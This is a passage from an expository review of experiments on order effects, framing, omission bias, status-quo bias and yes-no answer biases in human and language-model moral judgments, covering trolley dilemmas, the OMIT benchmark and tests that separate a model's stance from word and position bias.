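Starting with Switch left the ratings close to the baseline. Starting with Push lowered the ratings of all the cases that followed, and the rating for Switch fell below the midpoint of the scale. When Switch came first, 17 of 25 people agreed with flipping the switch, but when it came last, 17 of 25 disagreed. Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, only three went on to approve of Switch. Of the 17 who began by approving of Switch, 11 went on to disapprove of Push.

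Trap did not quite fit the proposal. People who judged it on its own were slightly against the act, yet its rating still fell when it came after Push. Wiegmann and colleagues therefore revised the condition to require only that people find the second act less objectionable than the first, even if they don't find it acceptable.

With 25 people in each order, the experiment could not have detected a small shift in ratings of Push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had about 700 ratings of Push in 2015 and found one, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 after Switch (*d* = 0.18). Ratings of Drop shifted more, from 4.8 to 4.3 (*d* = 0.31). Approval can evidently carry over too, so the influence seems to run in both directions, though unequally.

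Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that condemnation carries over more easily because people feel a need to justify prohibitions but not permissions. Someone who forbids pushing the man may think "You must not kill an innocent person" and then apply that rule to every later case, whereas someone who permits flipping the switch may not formulate a rule. Another explanation is that Push provokes a strong emotional aversion that lingers and affects the judgment of Switch, while the less emotional reasoning about Switch cannot overcome the aversion to Push.

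Wiegmann and Waldmann offer a third explanation, based on causal structure. In Switch, the act leads to the rescue by one path and to the man's death by another, whereas in Push the only path to the rescue goes through the death. When people judge Switch first, they attend to the path from the act to the rescue, but they cannot find a similar path in Push. When people judge Push first, they attend to the path from the act to the death. Switch also contains such a path, which now stands out and makes the act look worse.

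Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tested the last two explanations by reducing the cases' emotional force. They first replicated the usual effect with 162 people. Approval of Switch was lower when it followed Push (*d* = 0.60), while approval of Push did not change significantly with order. When they replaced the push with a remotely operated trapdoor, the gap in approval between the two cases still depended on order, but the change was not significant for either case alone.

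They then replaced the people with teacups. In one case, a lever diverts a toy train from five cups to one. In the other, someone stops a toy truck by throwing a cup at it. When the researchers asked whether the act broke a household rule against breaking teacups, the order of the cases made no difference. Order did matter when they asked a different group of 311 people whether one cup should be broken to save five. People found diverting the train less acceptable if they had judged the cup-throwing case first (*d* = 0.45), and throwing a cup more acceptable if they had judged the train case first (*d* = 0.27).

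Lingering aversion is an unlikely explanation when only teacups are at stake. The causal theory does not fit well either, because the teacup cases have the same causal structure as the originals and should have produced the same one-way effect. Mihailov and colleagues still take their results to support the causal theory overall, and suggest that causal paths matter less when the things sacrificed have no moral status of their own. They proposed this amendment after seeing the results, so it needs its own test. They also mention anchoring, in which a high first rating pulls up the second, and they call for a replication of the two-way effect. For now, it would be unsafe to test a model in only one order on the assumption that the other does not matter.

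### What carries an order effect in a model

Stateless calls carry nothing over from earlier requests, so they cannot show an order effect. Reversing the order of Switch and Push changes only which request arrives first, so getting the same results in both orders is not evidence of consistency. Stateless calls can provide a baseline, as the students who judged a single case did.

In a conversation, both the first case and the model's answer stay in the context. If Push comes first, the second verdict might change because the description of Push draws attention to the death in Switch. It might also change because the model stays in line with the verdict it has just given. A simple comparison of the two orders cannot tell these apart. To separate them, a researcher can vary what comes before Switch:

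| Condition | What the model sees before Switch |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing |
| Earlier case alone | Push, with a neutral task such as counting the people in the story |
| Own verdict | Push, the moral question and the model's own answer |
| Inserted verdict | Push, the moral question and an answer the researcher wrote in the model's place, approving in half the runs and disapproving in the other half |

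Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of presenting the earlier case without a verdict. Comparing the two kinds of inserted verdict shows how much the content of the earlier answer matters, because everything else stays the same. Inserting verdicts is especially useful when a model always gives the same answer to the earlier case. For example, text-davinci-003 always condemned Push in the study by Park and colleagues, so only an inserted approval could have shown how it would judge Switch after approving of Push.

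A model's earlier answer affects its next one only through the text in its input, unless the provider also retains hidden reasoning from the earlier answer. If the researcher inserts exactly the words that the model would have produced, the probabilities of its next answer are therefore the same as in the own-verdict condition. Any difference in effect between an inserted verdict and the model's own must come from the wording or the accompanying reasons. Asking for one-word answers removes most differences in wording and reasons.

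Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model approves of Switch in 90% of calls at baseline and 85% after reading Push without judging it. After an inserted approval of Push it approves of Switch in 95% of calls, and after an inserted disapproval in 60%. Left to itself, it approves of Push in 20% of calls. If its own verdicts work like the inserted ones, its approval of Switch after judging Push will be

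0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 67%.

The order effect is a drop of 23 points, of which 5 come from reading the case and 18 from having judged it. If a newer version disapproved of Push every time but was otherwise identical, its approval of Switch would be 60% and its order effect would be 30 points, although it would be no more sensitive to its earlier verdicts than the old version. Comparing the order effects of two models can therefore mislead unless the researcher also reports how each model judged the first case.

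Two further controls are worthwhile. One places unrelated judgments before Switch, to test whether any series of evaluations shifts the answer. The other reverses the second question to ask whether flipping the switch is wrong. A model that carries over its disapproval of Push will then answer "yes", while a model that repeats the word "no" will appear to approve. The researcher should also run the whole design with Switch before Push, to see whether the influence of one case on the other is as lopsided as it is in people.

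### Evidence from 2026

Two studies from 2026 cover parts of this design, though neither used Switch and Push or separated all three carriers. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) studied inserted verdicts. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with answers already filled in. These filled-in answers were 90% "no" in some histories, 90% "yes" in others and evenly divided in the rest.

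The history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons. Without a history, repeated answers to the same item agreed 96.9% of the time on average, so chance probably does not explain most of these changes. Five earlier questions had about the same effect as fifty. The average score moved by 13.5 points on items where the model had been most uncertain, and by 4.1 points where it had always given the same answer. If that pattern holds for moral cases, order effects will be largest on the dilemmas where a model's verdicts already vary the most.

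Earlier judgments shifted the models' answers more than other earlier text did. On the code questions, Temkit replaced fifty earlier, evenly divided judgments with fifty factual questions, such as what the capital of France is. The shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano, and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B.

The direction of the effect is much less clear, because either the paper's description of it or the signs of the reported scores must be wrong. Temkit describes the effect as a pull towards the prevailing answer, combined with a general drift towards "no". But the paper defines the score after a mostly negative history as the change in the probability of "no", and that score averaged −11.3 points, so the models said "no" less often. After a mostly positive history, "yes" became 5.3 points more likely. When Temkit measured the probability of the first word directly in GPT-4.1 Nano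 and Llama 3.2 3B, mostly negative histories also raised the probability of "yes".

The histories also contained correct verdicts, so a mostly negative history consisted mainly of bad code, offensive comments or unhealthy meals. This means that the earlier cases changed along with the verdicts. If models really answered "no" less often after such a history, one possible reason is contrast, since mediocre code may look better after a series of bad examples. Pairing the same earlier cases with opposite verdicts would help separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the verdicts.

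In a smaller experiment, Temkit kept three models' earlier answers in the conversation as they judged new items. When the items went from good to borderline to bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes this to the accumulating answers, but the items were also getting worse, which would raise the share by itself. This order produced no significant overall bias relative to the baseline. Alternating good and bad items did produce an overall shift, but it did not grow as the conversation continued. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model's own verdicts influence its later ones.

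Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested moral judgments more directly. They gave 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney. The patients are alike except that Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs. The model could choose Patient A, choose Patient B or decide randomly. In the main experiment, each model judged a series of these scenarios in one session. The researchers then repeated the experiment, asking each question in a new session.

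Models chose random allocation in 83% of cases within a session and in 64% of fresh calls. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the session format neither created nor inflated their main findings. They are right that it did not create them, since random allocation was still the most common choice in fresh calls. But the 19-point difference is hard to reconcile with their claim that the format did not inflate them.

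The ratings that accompanied these choices also changed between formats, by an average of 0.56 points in either direction on a seven-point scale for questions about fairness, responsibility and fault. Some ratings rose and others fell, so the average change was only −0.04 points when direction was taken into account. Of 130 comparisons between formats for individual models and questions, 72% were statistically significant.

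The fresh calls removed the earlier scenarios, but they also asked only one question each, whereas each prompt in the main experiment asked for the allocation and four ratings together. The 19-point difference could therefore come from the earlier patients, the model's earlier choices or the questions that accompanied the allocation. Replacing the model's earlier answers of "decide randomly" with "Patient A", while leaving the rest of the session unchanged, would show how much its own choices contributed.

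## The wording of the dilemma: gains and losses, acts and omissions

The best-known framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read that officials expected a disease to kill 600 people and had to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

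The options are the same in both versions, and each programme saves 200 people on average. Yet 72% of participants chose the certain programme when the text described the outcomes as lives saved, and only 22% did when it described them as deaths. People tended to avoid risk with gains and accept it with losses.

### How large the effect is in people

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments in which researchers described moral choices by either their good or their bad outcomes. The average effect in between-subjects designs was *d* = 0.50, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. On a yes-or-no question, 0.22 is roughly the difference between 45% and 55% approval. The original disease result is about 1.2 on the same scale, much larger than is typical.

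Training in philosophy does not seem to help with this problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study included a version of it, and philosophers showed a substantial framing effect, no smaller than that of other academics. Neither being told to reflect nor knowing about research on such effects reduced it. In Horvath and Wiegmann's shark vignette, by contrast, the wording did not significantly shift philosophers' ratings.

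Some researchers doubt that the two versions mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will. On that reading, the certain programme is more attractive in the first version, so switching is reasonable. David Mandel (2014), in *Do framing effects reveal irrational choice?*, found that the effect vanished when the text specified exact numbers. But Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing effects are robust to linguistic disambiguation*, still found it after removing the ambiguity. Writing "exactly 200" is easy, so anyone testing a model should do it.

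Much of the evidence on biases of this kind in models comes from general test batteries. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, but they used many kinds of decision-making scenarios, not specifically moral ones. The disease problem itself is a poor test of a model because textbooks have reprinted it and its results for decades, which makes contamination of the training data likely. A better test would use a new setting and new numbers. It could also include, as a positive control, a version in which the certain programme saves more people, which should make that programme more popular under both wordings.

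### Four studies of inaction

A dilemma's wording also determines which outcome requires someone to act. Omission bias is a preference for not acting, whichever outcome that leads to. Trolley cases are badly suited to detecting it. Baron and Goodwin (2020) point out in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that in a typical sacrificial dilemma, the consequences favour acting, while a bias toward inaction and a moral norm such as "don't kill people" both favour not acting. If a model refuses to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, either the bias or the norm could be the reason.

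*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies of this bias. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 people from a representative US sample, on 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people on these. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules, for example in deciding whether to allow medically assisted suicide. On these, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more often than people did. Obedience to rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, as Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

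The second study was preregistered (the researchers had committed to their plan in advance) and had 474 human participants. It replicated the omission bias and found that most of the models also leaned toward the word "no". To see how the two biases differ, take someone with a job they hate but that helps many people. Asked "Do you quit?" and then "Do you stay?", a respondent with omission bias stays both times, answering "no" and then "yes". A respondent with a yes-no bias answers "no" both times, and so stays in one version and quits in the other. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as the exception to the preference for "no". (The next section examines this bias, which Huang (2026) traces to the order and wording of the answers, in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*.)

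404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. Averaging the two versions would make the models look much more altruistic than people, although they were no more willing to act for someone else's benefit.

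The third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Both biases appeared again in the models. According to 404 Media, the researchers asked about doing something and about not doing it, and the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

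In the last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only been pretrained to predict text, another had been trained further (fine-tuned) as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Dolan quotes Maier as saying that efforts to align the model for chatbot use had induced these biases.

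This is good evidence that something in chatbot training matters, at least for Llama 3.1. It doesn't show which part matters, since the training changes many things at once, from following instructions to declining dangerous requests. The comparison with the pretrained model could also be misleading, because a model that barely understands that it should answer a question may choose almost at random, and random answers show no lean in either direction.

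### The injured deer

Thirteen dilemmas are too few for precise estimates about individual models. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark, OMIT, from 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying on the road in pain. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if you say so. Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? In the second version, the friend will euthanize it unless you intervene. Will you stop your friend?

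The two possible outcomes are the same in each version, but doing nothing leads to opposite ones. That gives four patterns of answers:

| "Will you have your friend do it?" | "Will you stop your friend?" | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Keeps suffering in both | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies in the second | Omission bias |
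| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |

The omission bias rate is the share of pairs in which a model answers "no" twice, and the action bias rate is the share in which it answers "yes" twice. The frame-consistent rate covers the remaining pairs.

To build the benchmark, Lee and colleagues took 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, and had GPT-5 rewrite them as pairs. GPT-4.1-mini then answered each pair as each of five philosophers (a utilitarian, a Kantian, an Aristotelian, a care ethicist and a contractualist). The researchers kept only the hardest cases, the pairs for which at least one persona favoured one outcome in both versions and another favoured the opposite outcome in both. The average omission bias rate of the eight main models was about 30% on the selected pairs, 17% on a random sample of all the usable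 pairs and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. The results below are therefore not estimates for moral dilemmas in general.

The last column gives the overall share of "no" answers, calculated from the published rates as (1 + omission bias rate − action bias rate) / 2. This formula works because the omission bias rate counts double "no" answers and the action bias rate counts double "yes" answers.

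| Model (tested 2026) | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent | All "no" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | 60% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% | 61% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% | 60% |
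| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | 49% |

In each of the three families with two sizes (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), the larger model had the lower omission bias rate. But a model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lowest rates and was inconsistent on 29% of pairs, mostly because it chose to intervene both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost three times Gemini's omission bias rate but was more consistent overall.

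A serious weakness of the benchmark is that "no" always means not acting. A model that answered "no" to every question would have an omission bias rate of 100%. Cheung and colleagues had already found that most of the models they tested leaned toward "no", so some of what OMIT counts as omission bias may be a preference for the word "no". This may be why GPT-4o, the exception in their early report, has the lowest rate in the table. Adding a third question, "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would help, because a model biased toward inaction should answer "yes" to it, while a model biased toward the word "no" should answer "no".

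### Prompts meant to reduce the bias

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt on the eight main models. In one, they told the model to think step by step before answering. In another, they asked for a tentative answer, then the strongest case for the opposite answer, then a final answer. In a third, they asked for a tentative answer and then told the model to imagine the situation with the default reversed. In the last, they asked the model to state a general moral principle and then apply it to the question.

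| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reversed default | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Prompting models to think step by step more than halved their average omission bias rate, but a rise in action bias offset about half of that reduction. The prompt made Llama-3.1-70B less consistent, because its omission bias rate fell only from 11.0% to 8.7% while its action bias rate rose from 4.6% to 16.5%.

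Stating a principle first raised the omission bias rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 49.1% to 89.6%, but lowered the average for the other seven models from 27.3% to 10.9%. Imagining the reversed default increased omission bias in every model, although it seems like the most direct remedy.

Lee and colleagues suggest that asking for a tentative answer first makes models less consistent. When unsure, a model may start with "no" and then use its reasoning to defend that answer, whereas a model that begins with a principle can apply it to both versions. The averages fit this explanation, but their check of the step-by-step reasoning supports it only weakly. Of 517 double "no" answers, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 turned into double "yes" answers. The models used the language of principles about as often in the pairs that became consistent (61%) as in those that turned into double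 "yes" answers (62%).

Noise may account for some of the remaining reversals. The researchers scored one pair of answers per model and scenario. A model that answered at random would produce 25% double "no", 25% double "yes" and 50% consistent pairs. After step-by-step reasoning, double "no" and double "yes" answers were equally common, as they would be if the remaining reversals were random. Repeating each question would show how many of the reversals are random.

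Fan Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, also found that debiasing prompts can backfire. The prompts greatly reduced three models' tendency to pick whichever option came first, but slightly worsened judgment biases such as anchoring.

### Is answering "no" twice a contradiction?

Many people hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Foot's distinction between a strong duty not to injure and a weaker duty to give aid is one version of this view. Someone who accepts it can refuse to have the deer killed, because that would bring about a death, and also refuse to stop the friend, because that would bring about more suffering. The two answers lead to different outcomes for the deer, but both follow from the same principle that one shouldn't intervene to bring about a serious harm unless the benefit is clearly larger.

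A little algebra shows the limits of this defence. Let *v* be how much better the person considers the quick death than the continued suffering (negative if they consider it worse). Let *c* be the weight they give to an outcome being their doing. They will have the deer killed only if *v* > *c*, and they will stop the friend only if −*v* > *c*.

For someone who cares only about outcomes, *c* is zero, and answering "no" twice is coherent only if the two outcomes are equal in value. If *c* is positive, answering "no" twice is coherent whenever *v* lies between −*c* and *c*, meaning that neither outcome is better than the other by more than *c*. The OMIT pairs were chosen because they are hard, so many of them may fall in that range.

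Answering "yes" twice requires both *v* > *c* and −*v* > *c*, which is possible only if *c* is negative, meaning that the person thinks intervening is good in itself, or at least that standing by is bad in itself. Few people believe that about an injured deer. The action bias rate, which gets less attention in the paper, is therefore stronger evidence of incoherence than an equal rate of double "no" answers would be. Gemini 2.0 Flash's action bias rate was 22.7%.

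Treating "no, no" as incoherent therefore also assumes that it makes no moral difference whether an outcome comes about through one's own intervention. Lee and colleagues make a similar assumption when they select scenarios. They expect a persona that applies its philosophy consistently to favour the same outcome in both versions, and they disregard its double "no" answers when looking for disagreements. A Kantian could reject this assumption, although a utilitarian would accept it.

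The authors have a reply, since they state that their measure does not imply that acting or not acting is morally better. They can therefore describe the rate as a fact about the models' preferences without taking a position on the ethics. They also give an example in which the doing-allowing distinction seems irrelevant. A model advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled but advises against arranging it if it isn't, even though the patient's condition, the risks and the benefits are the same in both cases. A patient who asks whether surgery is a good idea wants an answer based on those factors, and they don't depend on whether the operation is already scheduled.

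Their prompting results also support this reply. If models answered "no" twice because they held a principle about doing and allowing, reasoning about the case should usually leave the answers unchanged, but with step-by-step reasoning, two-thirds of the double "no" answers changed. The results from prompting for a principle are weaker evidence, because the model had to state its position without using any specific action verb from the question, which makes it difficult to express a principle about the difference between acting and not acting.

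The reply works for many pairs but not all. A third of the double "no" answers remained after reasoning, and some of them may reflect a principle. Models do lean toward rules in other tests. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that 19 of 22 models preferred the rule-following option in its basic scenarios.

Further tests could distinguish principle from bias. One could vary the deer's injuries from slight to hopeless. Someone who gives extra weight to their own interventions will at some point choose to have it killed, while a model that is merely biased toward "no" will keep refusing. The type of default also matters. In another OMIT pair, you owe money to a relative and have either not started the repayment or already scheduled a bank transfer. Letting your own transfer go through completes something you began, so it is not merely allowing an outcome. The doing-allowing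 distinction therefore does not easily justify a model's refusal both to start the payment and to cancel it.

### Old policies and new proposals

Models also show a related preference for whatever already exists. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026) gave chatbots policy trade-offs in which the policy was either new or already in force. In one pair of scenarios, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer is considering a rule that would pause wind turbines during bird migration and reduce the emissions the turbines save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

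The researchers wrote 24 base scenarios by combining four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off in each scenario from 1 to 100 percent in whole percentages, testing each value once for a new policy and once for an existing one. This produced 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy already existed and about 34% when it was new.

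ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times as high for existing policies. The two percentages give odds only about 4.5 times as high, (0.70/0.30) / (0.34/0.66). The larger number probably comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same scenario, which usually gives a higher ratio than overall averages do. The percentages are easier to interpret. The 28,800 responses came from only 24 scenarios on four topics, so the result may not extend to other kinds of policy. In separate tests, advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias.

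People show the same preference. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large, nationally representative sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Those told the layout was planned rated it lower than those told it already existed, and this difference was larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) links this tendency to omission bias, since supporting a new policy requires active endorsement, which can feel morally risky, while keeping an old one lets people avoid direct responsibility.

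Again, the preference can be reasonable. An existing policy may have a record of working, people may have made plans around it, and repealing it may be expensive. Such assumptions could affect a model's answer even if the prompt doesn't mention them. In a statement from the University of Waterloo, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes grants that favouring the status quo may be very good in other areas, such as proven medical advice. The wind-turbine pair also has the same weakness as OMIT, since "no" preserves the status quo in both versions.

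Because the size of the trade-off varied from 1% to 100%, the design could also show how much weight a model gives to a policy's already being in place. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot would introduce the turbine pause if it reduced the emissions savings by up to 10%, but would keep an existing pause if it reduced them by up to 40%. The chatbot would then accept a loss 30 percentage points larger to keep the pause than to introduce it. If the prompt added that introducing and repealing the pause both cost nothing, and that nobody had yet made plans around it, most of that gap should disappear, and any that remained would be hard to justify.

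## The form of the answer: yes or no, position and labels

In the OMIT pairs and the wind-turbine prompts, "no" always meant leaving things alone, so a model that favoured the word would have looked averse to action or to change. The same problem affects any verdict given as yes or no. Suppose a prompt describes a dying patient's request for help to end her life, and asks, "Do you approve of helping her? Answer yes or no." A model that replies "no" may be rejecting the act, or it may favour the word "no" whatever the question, or favour whichever option comes last. Repeating the same prompt, even a thousand times, cannot separate these explanations, because the verdict, the word and the position coincide every time.

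### Swapping letters and lines

An early attempt to separate such influences came from Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (2024). By symmetric moral consistency they meant choosing the same action after parts of a two-option question change places. They gave twelve models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several sizes of Llama 2, the MoralChoice scenarios with the actions labelled A and B, and made three kinds of swap. Two crude habits show how the swaps differ:

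| What changes places | A model that always picks the first line | A model that always picks "B" |
|---|---|---|
| The actions, while the letters stay | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| The letters, while the actions stay | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The whole lines, letter and action together | Inconsistent | Consistent |

A high score on one swap can therefore result from bias. Llama-2-13B tended to pick B in the ambiguous scenarios whichever answer it stood for, and its scores for swapping the letters and for swapping the lines differed by almost 80 percentage points.

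The average consistency score of the twelve models was 84.8% in the clear scenarios and 60.7% in the ambiguous ones, where tossing a coin would score 50%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average in the ambiguous scenarios changed with the labels, from 53.9% with A and B to 68.8% with C and D, and was 71.6% when it had to repeat its preferred option without any letter. Zhou and colleagues also adjusted the scores for both biases, but the strength of the adjustment depends on a constant that they chose to set at 0.1. Counting matches shows that something other than the content influenced the choice, but not what the model would choose without that influence.

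### Reversing the question

Huang designed tests to recover that verdict, or stance, and to measure each bias separately. Between June and August 2026, ten models judged twenty dilemmas, nearly all from Cheung and colleagues. Most models ran with several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations.

The first test uses ratings and never mentions yes or no. A model rates how acceptable the act is from 0 to 10, and rates the alternative in a separate call. If the act gets 7 and the alternative 4, the difference is 0.3 of the scale. Huang repeated the ratings with a scale of 0 to 100, with the ends of the scale reversed, and with questions about what is right or what one should do. The average difference is the stance θ, from −1 (firmly against the act) to +1 (firmly for it).

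The typical spread in θ between equivalent forms of the same dilemma was only 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. By comparison, each configuration's stances on different dilemmas covered at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 points. In the median configuration, random variation between repeats explained only about a tenth of the variance between forms, so more repeats would have added little.

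The second test forces a yes or no, but asks the question both ways: "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses the act when endorsing it requires a "yes", and *p*₋ the probability when it requires a "no". Then

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 (the stance)

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋ (the bias)

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" in 90% of calls and "no" to "Do you oppose?" in 30%. Its stance is 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2, slightly in favour of the act, and its bias *b* is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. It says "yes" to the second question 70% of the time, so 80% of its answers to the two questions are "yes". In general this share is (1 + *b*)/2, which is one half for a model without bias.

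Huang also printed the options in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". In the usual "yes or no" order, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, so it answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The published components imply a bias of −0.48 in the reversed order, or "no" about 74% of the time. The average of the two, −0.70, is the bias toward "no" with the effect of position removed. Half the difference between them, −0.21, is the bias toward the last option. The data behind these figures are incomplete, because only 43% of the planned sets of four matched prompts had a usable answer to all four.

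### Separating the word from the verdict

The −0.70 still mixes two things, because the word "no" also carries the negative verdict. To separate them, Huang asked models to answer with letters and varied which letter stood for "yes". Three imaginary respondents would answer as follows:

| Question | Key | Approves of the act | Drawn to the verdict "yes" | Drawn to the letter A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
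| Do you approve? | A = yes, B = no | A | A | A |
| Do you approve? | B = yes, A = no | B | B | A |
| Do you oppose? | A = yes, B = no | B | A | A |
| Do you oppose? | B = yes, A = no | A | B | A |

Each column has its own pattern, so the influences can be told apart even when all of them affect a model at once. Printing each key in both orders also separates the effect of position and brings the total to eight versions. Verdict attachment is the tendency to choose whichever letter means "yes", regardless of the question.

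In the results below, "apparent bias" is the bias in the usual order. It is the sum of the next two columns, apart from rounding. Negative numbers mean a bias toward "no" or, in the position column, toward the last option.

| Model and reasoning setting (2026) | Apparent bias | Word, order balanced | Position | Verdict attachment, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
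| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, none | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
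| GPT-5.4 mini, high | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5's strong lean toward "no" nearly vanished when it answered with letters instead, so the lean came almost entirely from the word and its position. The letter test covered only 11 dilemmas for this model, but a version with the labels 1 and 2 covered all 18 in the main analysis and gave a verdict attachment of −0.13, still far from −0.70. Sonnet 4.5 also had a pull of 0.40 toward the letter B, so replacing "yes" and "no" with A and B in a single fixed arrangement would have replaced the bias toward "no" with a bias toward whichever verdict was labeled B.

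GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, looked almost unbiased on ordinary yes-or-no questions, but when the answers were letters, it chose the one that meant "yes" about 71% of the time. In the yes-or-no questions, a bias toward the word "no" might be cancelling a bias toward the affirmative verdict. If the two simply add, the word bias would have to be about −0.45. But when the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict was still 0.36 and it showed no bias toward either word, which is some evidence against this explanation.

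An earlier version of the paper, from July 2026, reported verdict attachment near zero for every frontier model tested. The later version reversed that conclusion because three models added afterwards, Luna, GPT-5.4 mini and Sonnet 5, had large values. The five earlier models all stayed within about 0.1 of zero. Sonnet 5 also leaned slightly toward "yes", which undermines another pattern from July, a pull toward "no" that was substantial only in Claude models. Five models were too few to support either generalisation.

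### Could "no" twice be neutral?

"Approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites. Someone neutral about an act can honestly answer "no" to both questions, so Sonnet 4.5 might have been declining to take sides.

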